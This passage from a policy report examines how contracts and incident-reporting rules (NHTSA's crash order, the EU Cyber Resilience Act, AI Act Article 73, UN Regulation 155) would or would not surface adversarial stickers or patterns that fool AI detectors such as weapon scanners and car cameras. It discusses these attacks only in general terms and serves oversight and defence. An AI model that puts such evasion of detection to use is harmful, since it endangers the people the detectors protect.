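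The agreed list of test items fixes what the product is supposed to detect, which makes it harder to claim later that a missed item was outside its coverage. Evolv says it has consistently encouraged customers to test its products independently, so it should have little objection in principle. BBC News reported that Evolv had refused to let IPVM test the scanner, so the right to choose an outside tester is also worth including.

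The contract also needs a numerical pass mark. It could allow at most one miss in 46 walk-throughs for each category of item, which is enough to rule out a miss rate above 10 per cent. The 24 walk-throughs with large knives in the NCS4 test would have been too few to do that even if the scanner had found every knife. The buyer can hold the vendor's own claims to the standard in the FTC order, which requires evidence from qualified people who used objective methods that their profession accepts as reliable.

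Disclosure before signing matters because a vendor may already know of a weakness. Evolv had NCS4's draft results in December 2021, three months before Utica bought the company's scanners. A contract term covering only new discoveries would not have entitled Utica to those results. The notice period should start when the vendor learns of the problem, because waiting for a repair could delay the warning indefinitely.

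Model changes can affect many buyers at once. Evolv offered its Express 6.0 upgrade for all of the more than 2,000 scanners then in use and said it improved detection. A school can't check such a claim without test results from before and after the upgrade, and any tests it had already run would apply only to the old version. The contract can allow shorter notice for urgent security fixes, as long as the vendor provides the test results afterward.

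The logs should include alerts that staff cancelled and, for camera software, any stored detections that fell just below the threshold. A buyer could also ask the vendor for regular totals of the missed weapons that other customers have reported, without naming those customers. The FTC order already requires Evolv to keep records of customer complaints about the matters the order covers, but only the FTC has a right to see them.

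A right to end the contract helps a buyer much less if it has already paid for four years, so annual payments are safer. A contract can also provide for refunds, which the FTC could not obtain for schools in this case. A small district may not have enough bargaining power to get all five terms. Several districts could negotiate together, or share the cost of one test and agree in advance not to buy a scanner that fails it.

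## What mandatory incident reports capture and miss

Public reporting rules can cover a whole industry, whereas a contract can oblige one vendor to warn one buyer. But each rule applies only after a particular kind of event, such as a crash, a malicious attack or a serious injury. If a car misses an altered stop sign and drives through an empty junction, its maker may not have to report the failure.

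### Crashes with automation switched on

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required crash reports from companies that make or run automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), cover two kinds of system. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi.

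A company has to report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and someone died, someone went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The report is due within five calendar days of the company hearing about the crash. ADS crashes that lead to a tow-away have the same deadline. Lesser ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the ADS vehicle hit something, or it was the only vehicle involved.

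Companies have to report alleged incidents without waiting to verify them, even if the allegation comes from a news story or a lawsuit. Failing to report properly can cost them up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

A crash means a physical impact, but the order also covers a reporting company's car that contributed to a collision between others without being part of it. If a false stop sign makes a Level 2 car brake and two vehicles behind it collide with each other, the Level 2 car's maker may have to file a report.

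Showing a speed limit or stop sign on the dashboard, as the cars in the four-car study did, isn't a Level 2 function. If a driver relies on that display with Level 2 switched off and hits a pedestrian, the order doesn't require a report.

The manufacturer may also never hear of a crash that it should report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that many Level 2 cars record little about a crash or can't send it to the manufacturer. Most of these cars are privately owned, so the manufacturer may depend on the owner to tell it about the crash and that the driver-assistance system was on. A company whose cars send detailed data automatically will probably report more crashes than a rival whose cars don't, even if its cars are no less safe.

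### The order's status in late 2026

NHTSA kept the order but eased it, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal it. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes went from one day to five, and companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

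The order should run until April 2028, because the 2025 amendment extends the duty to report for three years from its issue on 24 April 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, however, gave the expiry date as April 2026. NHTSA had planned to propose a permanent regulation in November 2025, but its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, described the regulation as still being planned. In that notice, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it was asking the White House budget office to renew its approval for collecting the reports.

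NHTSA received fourteen comments, some of which asked for reports of near misses. It refused to require them because that would increase the burden on companies. It added that it also uses consumer complaints and news reports, and that a manufacturer has to report a safety defect whether or not the order applies. But if an altered sign fools a detector, the manufacturer would first have to decide that this is a defect.

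Without near-miss reports, a warning can come much later. In an invented example, a sticker on a stop sign makes 1,000 Level 2 cars drive through a junction. Ten hit something, and four of those crashes are serious enough to report. NHTSA gets four reports from 1,000 failures, and on average about 250 cars run the sign before the first reportable crash.

AV STEP, a separate, voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025, could have brought in more information about ADS vehicles. Participating companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety practices and reported regularly on their vehicles. The programme would not have covered Level 2 cars. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026.

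### Exploited flaws in connected products

Reporting under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't depend on a crash. The act applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the act's main technical requirements take effect.

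Manufacturers must report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available.

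The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply whether or not a detector's vendor has a repair. The act refers to a corrective "or mitigating" measure, so a safeguard such as extra bag searches might start the 14-day period even if the vendor has no repair to offer.

The act excludes vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules for vehicle safety, so a carmaker doesn't have to report an altered stop sign under the act, however strong the evidence of an attack. The manufacturer of a surveillance camera, weapon scanner or consumer drone would generally have to report an event that met the act's definitions.

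According to the law firm Freshfields, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A researcher's successful test doesn't meet that standard, although the act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily.

Freshfields notes that the duty covers products sold before the rest of the act applies. *CRA reporting obligations*, from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adds that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. This helps with detectors, because an old camera may stay on a wall for years after its last update. Manufacturers don't have to search their past records for attacks, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the 24-hour reporting period.

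The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it. For a school with a weapon scanner, that warning is more useful than an entry in a public database that nobody at the school reads. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, justifies the secrecy on the grounds that a collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. Authorities can also delay sharing a report.

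### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Before telling the authority, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This preserves the model, but not the sticker or coat that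 fooled it. The article doesn't require the authority to publish the report.

Article 73 could cover a camera that controls traffic lights, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in managing road traffic. If an adversarial patch made the camera miss a pedestrian and a car seriously injured that person, the provider would have an incident to report. Article 73 doesn't apply to type-approved cars, which the act leaves largely to separate vehicle legislation. School weapon scanners don't clearly appear on the high-risk list.

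The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, makes it unclear when providers must start reporting incidents under Article 73. It delays the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties and was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the delay may not cover it. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk appear to be among those delayed. Few providers, if any, are therefore likely to have a clear duty to report before December 2027.

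### Yearly reports from carmakers

UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, applies to cars sold in the EU and many other countries, but not in the United States. It requires manufacturers to show that they can find, assess and respond to cyber threats throughout a vehicle's life, and to keep monitoring their vehicles after selling them.

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of this monitoring, including relevant information about new cyberattacks, to the authority that approved the vehicle or to a technical service that does the authority's testing. It must also confirm that its protections still work. If the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security system. The regulation doesn't require any of this to be public.

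Unlike the US order, Regulation 155 can cover an attack that causes no crash. Its main weakness for defenders is slow reporting. A manufacturer that learns of a working attack just after its yearly report, and sees no reason to report sooner, could take almost 12 months to tell the authority. Other carmakers that use the same camera might never hear of the attack.

### Databases that anyone can contribute to

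Reporting to the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS is voluntary and has no deadlines, but they cover more kinds of events. The AI Incident Database includes alleged near misses as well as harm, so it could list a car that ran a stop sign without hitting anything. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to publish it.

MITRE ATLAS organises its entries by method of attack and accepts research demonstrations. One category covers attackers who reach a model through its physical surroundings, so an entry can list an adversarial object as the means of attack.

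Vendors don't have to give either database their video or logs. The databases are more useful for learning how an attack works than for learning how often it happens or which products it affects.

### Four events compared

The table shows how these rules would apply to four invented events if the products were sold in both the US and the EU, the rules were fully in force, and each event took place where the rule applies.

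| Event | US crash order | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 73 | UN Regulation 155 | Voluntary databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers hide a sign from a car on a closed course | No report: no crash and no public road | No report: doesn't cover cars | No report: doesn't cover cars | Unclear, even if the maker learns of the test | ATLAS could list it as research |
| A sticker makes a car pass a stop sign without a crash | No report | No report: doesn't cover cars | No report: doesn't cover cars | Unclear, even if the maker learns of it | Either could list it if someone notices and submits it |
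| The same sticker leads to a crash that sends a pedestrian to hospital | Report within 5 days, if Level 2 or ADS was on in the last 30 seconds | No report: doesn't cover cars | No report: doesn't cover cars | Unclear, even if the maker learns of the sticker | Either could list it if someone identifies the sticker |
| A weapon passes a school scanner and nobody is hurt | No report | Unclear if someone deliberately fooled the scanner; otherwise no report | No report: no serious harm, and probably not a high-risk system | No report: covers only vehicles | Either could list it if someone finds the weapon, though ATLAS would need a deliberate attack |

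Only the injury clearly requires a report, and only if it happens in the United States while automation is on. The unclear entries all depend on whether an object that fools a detector exploits a "vulnerability" in the legal sense.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An earlier EU law supplies the definition of a cyber threat, which includes any event or action that could adversely affect an information system, its users or other people. A pattern designed to make a scanner miss a weapon seems to fit that definition. Some security bodies already treat weaknesses of this kind as vulnerabilities. Examples are the CWE entry for adversarial inputs and Microsoft's CVE for its face and fingerprint sign-in.

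The argument against counting this as active exploitation comes from the term's definition, which requires that a malicious actor exploited the flaw "in a system" without its owner's permission. Someone who carries a patterned bag past a scanner hasn't entered its software or changed its data, and the bag is the kind of input the scanner is there to examine. US lawyers similarly disagree about whether tricking a robot counts as hacking it.

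A deliberate deception could instead count as a severe incident. TechTarget describes severe incidents as events that compromise sensitive data or involve malicious code, which would exclude deceiving a scanner with a patterned bag. The act's wording also covers harm to a product's ability to protect important "functions". Detecting weapons is a scanner's most important function, but a missed weapon may mean only that the scanner performed badly, not that anyone attacked it. A manufacturer could reasonably argue either way until a regulator or court decides.

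Regulation 155 similarly doesn't clearly require a manufacturer to report a sticker that fools a detector, though a cautious manufacturer would mention it in its yearly report. The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident. Those definitions are broad enough to cover the sticker. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, which the sticker leaves untouched. Its example threats mainly concern servers, communications, software updates and stored data.

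Under either law, an ordinary miss isn't an attack. If a scanner misses a knife that a student carries in a normal school bag, the manufacturer has a performance problem that parents would want to know about, but none of the rules in the table require the manufacturer to report it. The school's contract may be the only source of such a duty.

### What the crash form can record

In the third event, NHTSA would receive a report of a crash, but the report might not mention the sticker. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) lists more than 130 fields in the public data. It describes the form just before the 2025 amendment removed some fields. None of the listed fields records whether the car misread a sign, failed to detect an object or encountered anything that someone had altered.

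The road description is the field that comes closest to covering objects that fool a detector. Its options are no unusual conditions, an earlier traffic incident, a work zone, missing or degraded lane markings, "Other, see Narrative", and unknown. The lane-marking option includes markings that someone has altered, so it might fit a misleading sticker on the road surface. For an altered sign, the company would have to choose "Other" and explain in the narrative, a free-text field of up to 4,000 characters.

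Some other fields could provide indirect evidence:

| Field | What it might suggest | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Posted speed limit and speed before the crash | A car doing 85 mph in a 35 mph zone may have misread a sign | The driver may have set the speed |
| Type of road and the car's movement | A car going straight through a junction may have missed a stop sign | Another driver may have caused the crash |
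| Object or person hit | A car may have failed to detect a pedestrian | It doesn't show why |
| Whether video exists | Investigators could look for the sticker | The video isn't part of the public data |

Several crashes at one junction would be stronger evidence. NHTSA receives the location of each crash and could look for such a pattern. The public can't do this easily, because the agency removes addresses and coordinates to protect privacy and gives only the month of each crash.

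The company may not know about the sticker. If it first learns of the crash from an automatic message that an air bag has gone off, it can fill in the speed and the time without anyone visiting the junction. According to NHTSA, a company must update its report when it receives new information, but it doesn't have to look for more. The agency expects updates to only 9 per cent of Level 2 reports.

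A routine review at the agency is also unlikely to uncover the cause. NHTSA estimates in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that it will receive 9,574 reports and updates a year, and that three-quarters of them will take 15 minutes each to review and the rest an average of two hours. An analyst can read the narrative in 15 minutes but is unlikely to obtain the video and compare the sign in it with an unaltered one.

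When commenters on the 2026 notice asked for more detail about crash scenes, NHTSA replied that companies could put anything relevant in the narrative and that the agency could ask follow-up questions. This is reasonable for details a company knows are relevant, such as the timing of a traffic light, but it works less well for a sticker that neither the driver nor the company has noticed.

### What redaction hides

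The narrative is also one of three fields that a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The others are the version of the automation system and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Once a company properly files a request, NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel rules, so a redaction in the public data doesn't mean the agency has agreed that the text is a trade secret.

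Most large carmakers don't withhold their narratives, according to Lambert's (2026) investigation for the news site Electrek, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Lambert found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had withheld essentially none, while Tesla had withheld 99.9 per cent. Tesla also withheld the other two fields in almost every report. It accounted for nearly 4,000 crashes, or about 85 per cent of the industry's Level 2 reports.

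These figures are Lambert's own analysis, not official statistics. Readers can check them against the public files, which mark each redaction and include a field showing whether the company claimed confidentiality for the narrative. Anyone repeating the count should also read the narratives, since a company can claim confidentiality for a single sentence.

The total number of crashes is harder to reconcile with NHTSA's figures. If nearly 4,000 crashes are 85 per cent of the total, all companies together have reported about 4,700 since the order began. But NHTSA expects 3,704 initial Level 2 reports in a single year and says this matches recent experience. Lambert says the count has grown every year, so a steep rise in reports could explain part of the difference. The difference doesn't affect the finding that, unlike most of its rivals, Tesla withholds nearly everything.

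Tesla says the information it withholds is confidential business information. In a 2025 court case over the Washington Post's request for crash records, it argued that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its system performed. That could be true of version numbers linked to crash descriptions. It is a weaker reason for withholding the whole narrative, because NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the specific words they want to protect. The other carmakers' public narratives suggest that a company can describe a crash without revealing much, although Tesla's narratives may contain more because its cars collect more data.

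In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many reports months after the crashes they described. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If a sticker on a road sign caused a crash, a late report can be as much of a problem as a redacted one, because somebody may have removed the sticker or replaced the sign before investigators arrive.

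NHTSA can still learn about an adversarial object from a redacted report because it sees the full text, but almost no one else can. Researchers can't search Tesla's narratives for road signs that its cars misread, and other carmakers can't find out whether a crash involved a camera like theirs. NHTSA says it can't release confidential text even to state governments, so the state road department responsible for a stop sign might never see the only field that mentions a sticker on it.

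Lambert is recovering some of the missing information by matching the city, month, time, vehicle and speed in redacted reports to local news stories. This can identify a crash and the people who died. It would reveal an altered sign only if a reporter or the police had noticed it.

NHTSA's incident report form has no field that would reliably reveal an adversarial object. The narrative could mention one, but only if the company had found it, and the public would see that text only if the company hadn't withheld it. NHTSA could add a public tick box for signs or objects that someone may have altered. Companies could complete it in a few seconds, and outsiders could count suspected cases without learning the adversarial pattern. But most companies would probably tick "unknown" unless they also had to keep the car's video and check it for altered signs or objects.
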